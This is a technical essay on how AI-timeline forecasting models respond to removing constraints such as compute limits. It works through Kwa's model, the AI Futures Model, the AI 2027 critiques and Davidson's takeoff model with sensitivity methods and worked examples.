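The developer could reduce the slowdown by taking compute from its customers and from safety research. In Gan's scenario, half of a developer's compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. After losing 90% of its compute, the developer could put all the rest into capability research, which would then have a fifth of its original compute instead of a tenth. With b = 1 and z = 0.6, the slowdown would be 3.6-fold instead of 6.3-fold. But the developer would have no income from customers and would do no safety research, so few developers could keep this up for long.

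A removal test needs a precise statement of which flows change and when, what stays fixed, and whether the developer can reallocate its compute. For a tenfold cut, the statement could read: "On 1 January 2030, the developer loses 90% of the compute it uses for training, experiments and AI researchers. It keeps every model it has trained. Its remaining compute then grows at the same percentage rate as in the simulation without the cut. Its human staff is the same in both simulations, and it can't take compute from customers." If compute is instead held constant after the cut, it must also be held constant from that date in the simulation without the cut.

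## Which assumptions move the date most in published models?

Published timeline models contain between eight and several dozen assumptions, and only a few of these concern compute. The assumptions that have moved forecasts most are how much effective compute a milestone requires and how quickly software gets harder to improve. A model that uses the same compute path in every simulation can't test the effect of changing that path, so this doesn't show that compute is unimportant.

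### Three ways to measure sensitivity

The simplest method is to change one parameter, leave the others at their central values and see how far the date moves. It takes few runs, but the result applies only to that starting point. In the invented forecast, this method would make the chip shortage seem not to matter, because the power shortage would still be in place.

Another method is to vary one parameter while drawing the others at random, then plot the median date against that parameter. This averages over many starting points, but it can still hide an effect. If the parameter delays the milestone in half the runs and brings it forward in the rest, the line may be flat. A plot of medians also misses changes that affect only the latest dates.

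Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide up the variance of the date, which is a measure of its spread. A parameter's first-order index is

variance of (the average date at each value of the parameter) / variance of the date.

A parameter's first-order sensitivity index is the share of the variance in the forecast date that would disappear, on average, if a forecaster learned the parameter's true value. The total index also counts interactions, in which the effect of one parameter depends on the value of another.

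Suppose each shortage in the invented forecast has an independent 50% chance of occurring.

| Measure | Power | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved by removing it while the other remains | 10 months | 0 |
| Average delay it causes | 13 months | 3 months |
| First-order Sobol index | 90% | 5% |
| Total Sobol index | 95% | 10% |

The total indices add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction between the shortages. The chips' total index is double their first-order index, which means their effect depends on power.

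Sobol indices have their own weaknesses. A run that reaches the milestone in 2150 adds far more to the variance than one that reaches it in 2035, so a parameter can have a high index but barely affect the median date. Runs that never reach the milestone have no date to include in the variance. The standard calculation assumes that parameters are independent, whereas the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) deliberately links how fast AI improves at coding to how fast it improves at choosing experiments. The method also needs many runs. A common version takes N × (k + 2) for k parameters, or 175,000 for a model with 33 parameters and a base sample size N of 5,000. The published results below come from changing individual settings, comparing scenarios and plotting medians.

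These methods cannot measure how much an input matters if the modeller never varies it. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, often called Bio Anchors, estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI by comparing it with the human brain and with evolution. Her estimates ran from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP. She converted them into dates using single guesses for hardware prices, algorithmic progress and spending. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* objects that her final spread of dates, which had a median of about 2052, leaves out the uncertainty in these guesses.

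Cotra guessed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, although it had recently been halving about every 3.5 years. Over 30 years, that difference changes the amount of compute a dollar buys by about a factor of ten. She tested more conservative assumptions separately, but her headline spread of dates didn't include them. A reader of the comment added that including the missing uncertainty would make both very early and very late dates more likely.

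### Kwa's eight parameters

Kwa built his model for METR in about 15 hours as a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters by his count. It forecasts when AI will be able to do 99% of AI research and development. One equation describes how fast software efficiency, S, improves:

growth rate of S ∝ (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β

L is human labour, C is compute and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. Humans work only on the remaining tasks, so each of those gets twice as much human labour when AI can do half of all tasks, and 100 times as much when AI can do 99%. The exponents α and ζ set how strongly research responds to labour and compute, and β sets how quickly software gets harder to improve.

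A further equation links automation to effective compute, C × S:

ln(f / (1 − f)) = v × ln(C × S / E)

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v is the speed of automation. The fraction f follows an S-shaped curve that approaches but never reaches 100%, which Kwa chose as a conservative assumption. He also assumed that tasks can't substitute for one another, and that growth in AI capability doesn't speed up unless growth in its inputs does.

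| Parameter | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Tasks that AI could do in January 2026 (f) | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation (1/v) | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Difficulty of improving software (β) | 0.3 to 1 |
| Labour's share of the exponents, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Sum of the exponents, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Human labour | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
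| Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029; growth then falls from 2-fold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

Kwa calls these values educated guesses, based on other models and conversations. With them, the median date for 99% automation is late 2032, although he gives mid-2032 elsewhere in the same note. In most simulations, software becomes between a thousand and ten million times as efficient by 2035.

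He tested the model by plotting the median date against each parameter while the others varied at random. The difficulty of improving software (β) and the slowness of automation moved the date most, and the other parameters had modest effects. Setting β to 0.9 gives a median of 2034. The slowness of automation must exceed 3.6 to move the median to 2036. A later date requires high values of both, an interaction that single-parameter plots can't show.

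The speed of automation determines how far away the milestone is. Going from 50% to 99% automation takes 3 orders of magnitude of effective compute at the fast end of Kwa's range and 8.4 at the slow end. The difficulty parameter, β, determines how quickly the initial fivefold growth in software fades. If research effort stays the same, making software ten times as efficient halves its growth rate when β is 0.3 and cuts it to a tenth when β is 1.

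The relative weight of labour and compute hardly affects the date. Kwa explains that this is because both inputs are growing quickly, labour through automation and compute through purchases. In a run with every parameter at the midpoint of its range, compute and the human labour available for each remaining task both roughly double every year from 2030.

### The path that Kwa held fixed

Kwa gives ranges for only five of his eight parameters. Compute follows the same path in every simulation, so his sensitivity plot doesn't show the effect of faster or slower compute growth, but his equations can be used to calculate it. The table uses the midpoint of each range, with the slowdowns in compute and hiring assumed to begin in January 2030.

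| Compute from 2030 | Date of 99% automation |
|---|---|
| Keeps growing 2.6-fold a year | January 2032 |
| Follows Kwa's path | August 2032 |
| Stops growing | About 2045 |

Removing the slowdown brings the date forward by only about half a year, partly because AI has covered two-thirds of the distance in orders of magnitude by 2030. Stopping compute growth delays the date by about 13 years. All remaining growth in effective compute then has to come from software, while research gets harder and no new chips are available for experiments.

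A modeller could therefore report that compute barely affects the date or that it affects the date more than anything else, depending on which change they tested. The weight given to labour would matter much more in the run where compute stops growing, since labour would be the only research input still increasing.

Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless someone deliberately slows AI down or progress "hits a wall". He uses "wall" to mean that growth in compute and human labour slows around 2030, researchers make no breakthroughs in architecture, and companies find no new way of spending resources to improve performance.

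Lifland objected that the probability Kwa's model assigned to 99% automation before 2040 seemed implausibly high. Kwa replied that his overall view was more uncertain than the model's output. He would like to check the model against data from before 2026, but AI did so little research before 2025 that there is hardly any data to use.

### The time horizon in the AI Futures Model

According to Kwa's summary of the developers' sensitivity analysis, three uncertain inputs have the greatest influence on the date of the Automated Coder in the AI Futures Model: how long the time horizon currently takes to double, how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs, and whether successive doublings get easier or harder. These inputs determine how much effective compute the model requires for an Automated Coder.

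The parameter for how much harder each doubling gets has the largest reported effect. A value of 1 means every doubling takes the same increase in effective compute. Below 1, each doubling takes a smaller increase than the one before, so growth is superexponential. Kwa found that changing this parameter could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

A small change in this parameter matters so much because it compounds. Suppose a milestone is 20 doublings away and the next doubling takes five months. (The model measures the steps in effective compute, but months are easier to follow.)

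| Length of each doubling | Time to the milestone |
|---|---|
| 8% shorter than the one before | 4.2 years |
| Constant | 8.3 years |
| 5% longer than the one before | 13.8 years |

This parameter also determines how much the required horizon matters. If the milestone turns out to be 30 doublings away, the date moves by just over four years when every doubling takes the same time, but by only seven months when each is 8% shorter than the last. Testing the required horizon will therefore show that it has little influence in a superexponential run and a large influence in an exponential one.

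The range from 2028 to 2049 also depends on the other settings. Kokotajlo pointed out that the parameter can go above 1, which could delay the date indefinitely. When he set it to 1 with his own values for everything else, the model gave 2034 or 2035 on different occasions. Another user of the model's website made the same change and got 2042.

The developers made the five most influential parameters the main controls on that website. Some of these parameters matter mostly after the Automated Coder arrives. The developers also added checkboxes that switch off parts of the model, so users can see how the results change without them.

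After AI takes over coding, different parameters matter most. The time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence depends most on how quickly AI gains research taste, which is skill in choosing experiments and learning from them. Kwa's summary also lists the effect of having a tenth of the experiment compute among the factors that could stretch this period beyond six and a half years. Compute can therefore matter more for how long takeoff lasts than for when it begins.

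### Changing the trend and its slope

In December 2025, the model's median date for the Automated Coder was 2029 with Kokotajlo's settings. He reported in the AI Futures Project's post that replacing superexponential horizon growth with a pure exponential moved the median five years later, to 2034. Keeping the exponential but using the doubling time of about four months seen in recent models gave a median of 2030.

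The two changes to the trend therefore almost cancel out. A forecaster who assumed exponential growth would need to know the current doubling time to within a few months to use the model to distinguish the early 2030s from the mid-2030s. Kokotajlo also moved his own median earlier in the first quarterly update of 2026, partly because of a shorter estimate of the doubling time.

Kokotajlo wasn't sure that he should have kept his other settings fixed. Changing one parameter at a time can produce combinations that nobody believes. For example, someone who switches from assuming superexponential growth to assuming exponential growth has changed their view of what a time horizon measures, so they might also change the horizon they think an Automated Coder needs.

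He also doubted that the recent speed-up was evidence of superexponential growth, because progress had accelerated on other benchmarks too, including ones where nobody expected superexponential growth. He thought a more likely cause was that companies had started using much more compute for reinforcement learning in 2024. The growth in that compute would have to slow once reinforcement learning took up most of the training compute.

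### Whether uplift is a firmer basis

Kwa left time horizons out of his model because he thinks they are too poorly defined to settle whether growth is superexponential. He would rather measure uplift, the factor by which AI assistance multiplies research labour. In his model, an uplift of 1.6 means that AI can do 37.5% of the tasks, since 1/(1 − 0.375) is 1.6.

Kwa argued that even rough estimates of uplift are evidence against very late dates. He took an uplift of 1.6 at the start of 2026 from the AI Futures Model's website and assumed that AI could do at most 20% of research tasks at the start of 2025. He then extended the S-shaped curve through those two points. On that curve, AI can do 95% of research tasks when its time horizon reaches 14 years, whereas Lifland's median requirement for an Automated Coder was about 125 years. Kwa concluded that the milestone should arrive before about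 2045, even if horizon growth is only exponential.

Lifland doubted that uplift gave much narrower ranges. He said the 1.6 on the website was out of date and should have been 1.8. He also thought there was very little evidence about current uplift or about whether automation follows the curve Kwa assumed.

The calculation is fragile. Kwa measures the steepness of the curve by the yearly change in ln(f/(1 − f)), which is 0.88 with his figures. Correcting the uplift to 1.8 raises the steepness to 1.16. If AI could already do 30% of the tasks at the start of 2025, and uplift a year later was 1.6, the steepness falls to 0.34. A modest error in one early estimate can change the speed of automation by more than half. That speed is one of the two parameters that matter most in Kwa's model.

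Asking developers about their productivity may not provide the missing data, because an earlier METR experiment found that people overestimated how much AI helped them. Kwa suggests running repeated trials that compare work with and without AI, or having judges rate the difficulty of each task in records of real coding sessions. After talking to him, Lifland agreed that uplift could plausibly be a better basis than time horizons by the end of 2026. Kokotajlo said he would prefer to extrapolate uplift if someone had measured it well every six months for several years.

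### Where the five extra years came from

The December 2025 model gave a much later date than the AI 2027 model it replaced, and the AI Futures Project estimated how much each change contributed to the delay. This works like a removal test in reverse, because the modellers added limits the earlier model lacked and recorded how much later the date became.

The group compared the old and new models on the same milestone, the superhuman coder from AI 2027. With Lifland's median parameters and superexponential growth, the old model gave January 2027 and the new one December 2031.

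| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Weaker speed-up of research by AI before full coding automation | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute included as a research input | 1 year |
| Updated parameter estimates | 1 year |

Better modelling of how AI speeds up research, including the correction of an error in the old model, moved the date most. Assumptions about compute account for between one and two years, because the one-year delay from slower growth covers both compute and staff. Most of the parameter updates concerned the time horizon, where slower progress than expected at 80% reliability accounted for about 0.6 years.

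The total depends on which version of the old model is the starting point. With exponential growth, the old model gave September 2028, so the gap to the new model was a little over three years instead of five. The group used the superexponential version because the new model's median settings also imply superexponential growth.

As with the power and chip shortages, the shares can depend on the order in which a modeller changes the assumptions. Suppose a milestone is 5 orders of magnitude away. In the old version of a model, compute grows by 0.6 orders a year and software by 0.8. In the new version, both grow by 0.4 because the modeller expects fewer chips and less help from AI. The total wait rises by 32 months.

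| Order of the changes | Delay from slower compute | Delay from slower software |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 7 months | 25 months |
| Software first | 15 months | 17 months |

Slower compute causes twice as much delay when software has already slowed. In the AI 2027 revision, two of the changes interact even more directly. The old model treated labour as the only input to software progress, so a lower compute projection couldn't slow research by reducing experiments. Once the modellers included experiment compute, the same lower projection would slow both training and research. Without running the test, we therefore can't conclude that restoring the old compute projection in the new model would bring the date forward by exactly one year.

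### The Full Takeoff Model's date on new inputs

The Full Takeoff Model originally put AGI at around 2040 with Davidson's best-guess settings. Its Monte Carlo simulation, which replaced single guesses with ranges, gave a median of 2045, according to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*. That moved the date by about five years, as much as the whole revision of the AI 2027 model.

Epoch AI, which wrote the model's code, published side-by-side scenarios and what it called a superficial analysis of how much each parameter matters. Later data provided a better test. By 2025, researchers had found that training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithms were improving about threefold a year. Together, these rates imply that effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original model.

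A 2025 revision of the inputs to Davidson's model also lowered the compute required for full automation, from 10³⁶ FLOP to about 2 × 10³² FLOP. The new figure follows from the assumption that the AI systems of late 2024 could do 2.5% of AI research tasks, and from the model's gap of about six orders of magnitude in compute between 1% and 100% automation.

| Inputs changed | Date of full automation |
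|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Faster growth in effective compute alone saves about 5 years and the lower requirement alone saves about 8, but together they save only 11, because lowering the requirement saves less time when effective compute is growing quickly. The lower requirement also rests on weaker evidence, since the 2.5% was a guess from a plausible range of 1% to 10%. The revision then allowed for slower growth in spending and averaged an early, a central and a late scenario, which gave a date of about 2030.

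Davidson also ran the model without AI's contribution to research and the economy before AGI. In his central scenario, takeoff (the time from 20% to 100% automation of economic tasks) lengthened from 5 years to 14. In a scenario where AGI needs less compute, it lengthened from 3.7 years to 16.5, and in a conservative one from 27 to 46.5. Removing AI's contribution therefore made takeoff 1.7 to 4.5 times as long, depending on the other assumptions.

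Raising the compute requirement for the hardest tasks in this model can unintentionally make the investment boom start earlier. Suppose a user decides that these tasks need 1,000 times as much compute as Davidson assumed, but keeps the requirement for 20% automation at 10³² FLOP. The requirement for full automation rises to 10³⁹ FLOP, and the gap between 20% and 100% automation widens from four orders of magnitude to seven. The model uses the same gap to calculate the requirements for easier tasks, so the requirement for 5% automation falls about 12-fold. Investors in the model start spending much more when AI can do 6% of tasks, so the boom arrives about two and a half years earlier.

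Davidson's conclusion that a slower takeoff goes with an earlier AGI date also assumes that the compute requirement for AGI and the usefulness of AI labour in research stay fixed. If they do, a wider gap between the compute needed for 20% of tasks and for AGI lets AI do 20% of tasks sooner, so it helps with research for longer. But whatever slows takeoff in reality might also make AI labour less useful in research, and AGI could then arrive later even with the same compute requirement.

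### GATE and investment that responds

According to the AI Futures Project, Epoch AI's GATE model predicts AGI in 2034 under its median settings. That date falls between the original and revised dates from the Full Takeoff Model, which uses a similar compute threshold.

A removal test in *GATE* measures how far the date moves once investment and output have responded, whereas in Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model the modeller supplies the path of compute. If a user of *GATE* makes it cheaper to expand compute quickly, the model's planner can buy more of it. The extra compute allows more automation, which raises output and pays for further investment.

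GATE's users can also change how the model's planner invests. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how much automation each amount of compute will bring. An optional setting makes the planner uncertain about this, so it learns from results as AI improves. Epoch AI expects uncertainty to reduce investment and slow automation. Another setting makes the planner undervalue research whose benefits spread to the rest of society, so it spends too little on hardware and software. Either setting could delay the date even if power, chips and data were as plentiful as before.

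## Why might a model's date stay the same when a constraint is removed?

If removing a constraint doesn't change a model's date, the constraint may not affect when the milestone arrives. Or it may have an effect that the model can't capture. The date is the same in both cases, so the modeller has to examine how the model works to tell which is true.

### When the constraint has no effect

The invented forecast showed two reasons why a sound model's date might stay the same: the milestone arrives before the limit binds, or another limit takes over, as power did when only the chip shortage ended. The developer may also have enough of another input, such as AI labour, to make up for the scarce one.

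Each of these explanations implies that the date would move under different conditions. A harder milestone would arrive after the power shortage began, ending both shortages would speed up compute growth, and freezing the supply of AI labour would make chips matter more. A modeller who concludes that a constraint doesn't affect the date should be able to name a condition under which it would, and show the date moving under that condition. If the date doesn't move under any condition, the model is probably faulty.

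### When the model can't register the effect

The date may stay the same because the input that was changed isn't connected to the output. The version of the AI 2027 model that starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, needs a date for when AI will reach a top score. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to past scores, which put that date in 2026, but the simulation didn't use the curve. Each forecaster entered his own range, from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and from August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. A computational physicist who writes as titotal pointed this out in June 2025 after reading the code, and the modellers replied that the curve had informed their ranges. Someone who changed the RE-Bench scores and reran the simulation would have got the same date, because the scores affected the simulation only through the forecasters' judgement.

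The published date may also not come from the model. Lifland told Filan (2026), in episode *50* of the AXRP podcast, that the scenario's timing was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. They added the timelines model later, mainly to explain their reasoning. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, so removing a constraint from the model would have changed the year in the title only if the result had surprised the group enough to start again.

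The date may also stay the same because the trend being extrapolated already reflects the constraint. Suppose the time horizon doubled every 4.5 months while a packaging shortage held compute growth to 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, and software added another 0.4. Ten more doublings at that pace take 45 months. Without the shortage, compute would have grown by 0.8 orders a year and, if the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of effective compute, each doubling would have taken 3.75 months. Ending the shortage should therefore save 7.5 months, but a model that only extends the 4.5-month trend gives 45 months either way. If the modeller represents the shortage by subtracting 0.2 orders a year from the trend, the model counts it twice and the wait becomes 56 months.

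Refitting a model can also cancel the effect of a change. Suppose effective compute grows by 1.0 orders of magnitude a year and the horizon again doubles every 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 0.375 orders. To test faster software progress, a modeller raises the growth of effective compute to 1.4 orders a year and refits the model to the historical trend. Each doubling now takes 0.525 orders, which is still 4.5 months of growth, so the date doesn't change. The modeller should have kept the requirement at 0.375 orders and raised only future growth, which would have shortened each doubling to 3.2 months. The risk is greatest in models that infer the milestone's requirement from the horizon trend, as the AI Futures Model does.

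Finally, one term may dominate the result, or the statistic the modeller reports may not reflect a change in the forecast. The AI 2027 time-horizon model had both problems.

### A horizon that becomes infinite after 45 months

Peter Johnson examined the model's code in 2025 and reported that its forecast date hardly depended on how long a task AI could already do. He attributed this to the option of superexponential growth and to how greatly AI speeds up research in the model. He also objected that the trends continued without any resource limit, either on the work of AI agents or on the chips their experiments would need. In June, titotal published the algebra behind the superexponential part.

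In that part of the model, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes t months and each later one takes d times as long as its predecessor, n doublings take

t × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d) months.

As n increases, dⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches t/(1 − d), which is 45 months when t = 4.5 and d = 0.9. The horizon grows without limit as month 45 approaches, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. The 45-month limit doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the horizon that the milestone requires, because neither appears in t/(1 − d).

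The table compares this curve with exponential growth at a fixed doubling time of 4.5 months. A working month is 167 hours. The two longer thresholds are the middle and top of Lifland's range for a superhuman coder.

| Starting horizon | Required horizon | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1 month | 28 months | 42 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 37 months | 73 months |
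| 15 minutes | 1,200 years | 41 months | 104 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1 month | 45 months | 203 months |

Going from 15 minutes to a working month takes 9.4 doublings. Going from 15 nanoseconds, a starting point 60 billion times lower, takes 45.2. Under exponential growth, the 36 extra doublings would add more than 13 years. On the superexponential curve they add only 16 months, because later doublings take almost no time, with the 45th taking little more than a day.

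The threshold has almost as little effect on the date. Raising it from the bottom of Lifland's range to the top adds only 13 months on this curve, compared with more than five years if the doubling time is constant.

The date does respond to t and d. Lifland and Jurkovic's 80% interval for the current doubling time, 2.5 to 9 months, puts the singularity between 25 and 90 months away. They gave d no range and used a hand-picked value of 0.9 in every superexponential run. Raising d to 0.95 would put the singularity 90 months away instead of 45. That 45-month delay is almost three times the 16-month delay from the 60-billion-fold change in the start.

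The curve also affects the result of a removal test. In a superexponential run with typical settings, the horizon becomes infinite within 45 months of March 2025, or by December 2028. The modellers assumed that investment and hiring would slow only from 2029, so AI reaches any required horizon before the slowdown begins, and removing the slowdown doesn't change the date. Unless the horizon really will become infinite by the end of 2028, the unchanged date doesn't show that the milestone will come before the slowdown.

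### Why the median moved and the peak didn't

In the full model, Lifland gave a 45% probability to superexponential growth, 45% to exponential growth and 10% to subexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% longer than the last. With a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still around mid-2026, although the median had moved to 2035.

A simplified version shows how both can happen. It keeps Lifland's probabilities and the range of doubling times, sets the required horizon at one working month, and leaves out everything else, including AI's help with research.

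| | Start at 15 minutes | Start at 15 nanoseconds | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | Autumn 2026 | Late 2027 | 13 months |
| Median | Mid-2028 | Mid-2035 | 7 years |
| 90th percentile | Late 2031 | After 2100 | Over 70 years |

With the lower start, the superexponential runs still finish within a few years of each other and form a tall peak in the distribution. The exponential runs take 17 years at a typical doubling time, and their finish dates spread over decades. Because only 45% of the runs are superexponential, the first half to finish must include some of the fastest exponential runs. The median therefore falls between the two groups, where few runs finish.

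A median in such a place is unstable. If Lifland had given superexponential growth a 60% probability and exponential growth 30%, the median for the 15-nanosecond start would have been mid-2031, four years earlier, though the peak would have barely moved.

The simplified model and the full model both give a median of 2035, partly by luck. The full model assumes longer required horizons and a slowdown from 2029, which delay the date, but it also assumes that AI speeds up research, which offsets the delay.

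In the RE-Bench version of Lifland's original forecast, titotal found that removing the speed-up from AI hardly moved the most likely date but made the median four years later. Here too, someone who looked only at the most likely date would have concluded that AI's help with research made no difference.

### How little compute could do

The speed-up from AI reduced the effect of everything else in the model, including compute. At each step, the code calculated the pace of progress as the average of an algorithmic rate and a compute rate, each set to 1 for its 2024 pace. As AI approached the superhuman coder milestone, the algorithmic rate rose from 1.1 to a median of 8.5. The compute rate stayed at 1 until the slowdown.

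Compute therefore supplied almost half of the total pace at the start and about a tenth (0.5 out of 4.75) by the end. The algorithmic rate didn't depend on compute.

These rates cut every wait roughly in half. The time from a 15-minute horizon to a one-month horizon falls from 28 months to 15, and the delay from starting at 15 nanoseconds falls from 16 months to less than 9. If compute had permanently stopped growing in March 2025, reaching the one-month milestone would have taken 22 months instead of 15.

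Part of this came from a programming error. According to *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, which gives the AI Futures Project's views as of early December 2025, Lifland had meant the speed-up to grow more slowly at first. Halfway to the superhuman coder, AI should have made algorithmic progress 1.87 times as fast, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. Correcting the error moved the model's median date nine months later.

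The correction also makes the wait depend more on compute. With the intended rates, the 28-month wait becomes 18 months, or 30 months if compute stops growing. Halting compute growth lengthens the wait by almost a year instead of seven months. The formula still leaves out the effect of scarce chips on research, which was Johnson's complaint.

### Lifland's replies

Lifland first disputed that the model was insensitive. The medians in Johnson's chart ranged from 2027 to 2035, which seemed very different to him. He thought it reasonable for the peaks to fall around 2027 and 2028 in every case, because he expected compute and algorithmic progress to slow in about 2029. The similar 10th percentiles also made sense to him, because growth might be superexponential.

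Both men described the chart correctly. Johnson focused on the peak and the runs that produced it, while Lifland focused on a median that depended largely on the exponential runs. But the reply didn't explain why a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds would leave a substantial chance of a superhuman coder within a year or two.

Lifland then agreed that this behaviour was wrong. He said that if AI had such a short horizon, he would think rapid superexponential growth much less likely, so the model's settings made sense only for AI's horizon at the time. He called the implementation crude and suggested giving each run a chance of turning superexponential after every doubling, instead of deciding at the start.

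In its later response, the AI Futures Project derives the expression t/(1 − d) and proposes a different remedy, which is to lengthen the first doubling whenever the starting horizon is lowered. If doublings get easier because AI is more capable, a less capable AI must be at an earlier, slower point on the same curve.

Halving the starting horizon to 7.5 minutes delays the forecast date by 1.7 months if the first doubling still takes 4.5 months, but by 5 months if the modeller moves AI back along the curve. Starting from 15 nanoseconds would delay it by 16 months with the first method and about 159 years with the second. The original model was insensitive to the starting horizon partly because a user could change the horizon without changing the matching doubling time.

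The right treatment depends on why someone lowers the starting point. If AI turns out to be half as capable as the modellers believed, they should move the starting point back along the curve. But if METR has overestimated the length of every task by a factor of two, the measured doubling time is still 4.5 months, and the curve implies a delay of less than two months.

Lifland continued to defend superexponential growth itself, and the AI Futures Project's response gives two arguments for it. First, an AI that outperforms humans at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because the horizon measures how long the tasks take humans. An AI could reach an infinite horizon after a finite amount of progress only if growth were superexponential at some stage. Second, long tasks depend heavily on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that learns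 those skills for one long task should be able to use them in longer ones.

Neither argument shows that the horizon will become infinite within 45 months, or that each doubling should take 10% less time. The group acknowledges that growth might stay close to exponential until AI is nearly superhuman. To test his intuition, Lifland estimated how hard various doublings would be before working out what value of d his estimates implied. Comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks gave a d of about 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave about 0.7. He concluded that a constant d was too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones.

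Past data can't settle the question. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's measurements and found that they fit almost equally well. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Johnson added that the modellers risked using the same evidence twice, because the model included both superexponential growth and AI's help with research, and either could explain the recent acceleration in time horizons. Lifland replied that they were separate processes. That is true, but if one of them fully explains the acceleration, the acceleration is no evidence for the other. The later response accepts that the recent acceleration is weak evidence and relies on the conceptual arguments.

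Lifland finally argued that imperfect models are worth publishing, because forecasters can't avoid intuitive estimates and a published model at least lets others see and criticise the reasoning. He agreed that more removal tests would have been better, but guessed that they would have taken much longer without changing the conclusion that a superhuman coder by 2027 was plausible. Johnson did not object to publishing, but wanted the modellers to state the dominant assumptions prominently and show what happened when they changed the inputs.

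The corrections partly support both Lifland and his critics. Fixing the problems that Johnson and titotal raised, along with a few smaller ones, moved Lifland's median for the time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%, so an early date was still plausible, as Lifland had guessed, but no longer more likely than not.

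### What later versions changed

In May 2025 Lifland gave the shortening factor a range and let superexponential growth begin at longer horizons in some runs, so the current horizon affects the forecast date again. If doublings start to shorten only once AI has an eight-hour horizon, an AI starting at 15 minutes must first complete five full-length doublings. Starting at 7.5 minutes adds one more, or 4.5 months, and starting at 15 nanoseconds adds more than 13 years. But a quarter of the runs still began with the original superexponential curve, so the peak from those runs could remain.

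The December 2025 model measures the steps in effective compute instead of months. If the first doubling takes 0.4 orders of magnitude and each later one takes 0.92 times as much as the one before (the group's median), the horizon becomes infinite after 0.4/0.08 = 5 orders of magnitude. The date of this singularity depends on how quickly the developer accumulates that compute, so a compute limit can delay it even though the horizon grows superexponentially. In the invented forecast, the 5 orders take five years without the power and chip shortages and 16 months longer with them.

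That model also makes software progress depend on experiment compute, which addresses Johnson's objection about chips. It no longer includes the RE-Bench component. Its simulations begin in 2012, so users can compare the early part of a run with what happened.

The group's August 2026 update, *q2 5 2026 timelines update uplift and revenue* (2026), adds AI's uplift to coding and revenue to time horizons as ways to estimate when AI will be able to replace a company's coders. Superexponential growth matters much less under the uplift method than under the time-horizon method. Each forecaster weights the three methods, and the model combines them. Removing a constraint may therefore barely move the combined median if it changes the date under only one method, so a removal test should also report each method's result.

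### Finding the cause

A modeller can use six tests to narrow down why the date stayed the same. It makes sense to run them in this order because the first ones take little effort and catch the most basic errors.

The modeller should tighten the constraint to an absurd value, for example by having compute stop growing tomorrow or fall to a thousandth of its present level. Relaxing a constraint that isn't binding has no effect, however far it is relaxed. If every run gives exactly the same date, the input isn't connected to the output, or someone has entered by hand a quantity that the model should calculate from it. If the date moves by months when simple arithmetic suggests years, another term probably dominates. If the date moves a lot, the input is connected and the original result may be correct.

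Absurd values can take a model outside the range it was built for, and the AI Futures Project points out that it's unclear what a one-millisecond coding horizon would mean. The modeller should therefore also try a modest change. If growth is exponential, halving the starting horizon should delay the forecast date by one full doubling time. In the original AI 2027 model's superexponential runs, the delay was 1.7 months instead of 4.5, so a modest change reveals the same problem as the absurd values.

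To find where removing a constraint stops having an effect, the modeller plots each intermediate quantity with and without the constraint and looks for the first that doesn't change. For a power limit, these quantities are the number of chips running, training compute, experiment compute, software efficiency, effective compute and the time horizon.

If the number of running chips stays the same, another limit is now holding it down or the compute curve already allows for scarce power. If compute rises but effective compute doesn't, something, such as a data shortage, is offsetting the gain. If effective compute rises but the horizon doesn't, the horizon may be following a trend over calendar time. The modeller should also compare the fitted parameters in the two versions. If a requirement rose along with effective compute, refitting cancelled the change.

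These plots can also show when a model relies too heavily on substituting one input for another. If software efficiency grows a millionfold while the number of chips stays fixed, the unchanged date is only as believable as that growth.

**3. Each curve can be run alone.** The modeller repeats the removal test with all the probability on superexponential growth, then with all of it on exponential growth. If the date changes under only one curve, the combined result depends on the weights, and the modeller should publish the separate results. If it changes under neither, the choice of curve doesn't explain why the date stayed the same. Repeating the test with AI's help with research switched off shows whether the speed-up from that help is hiding the constraint's effect on the date.

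If removing a limit hardly changes the date from a superexponential curve, t/(1 − d) also needs to be calculated. If that value falls before the limit begins, the curve alone guarantees that the limit won't affect the date in a typical run.

If removing the power and chip limits separately leaves the date unchanged but removing both moves it, the two limits are tied. Five constraints make ten pairs, so removing all five at once first saves time. If the date still doesn't move, the pairs don't need testing, because either none of the limits binds before the milestone or the model can't represent their effect on the date. If removing all five moves the date but removing any pair doesn't, three or more limits are tied.

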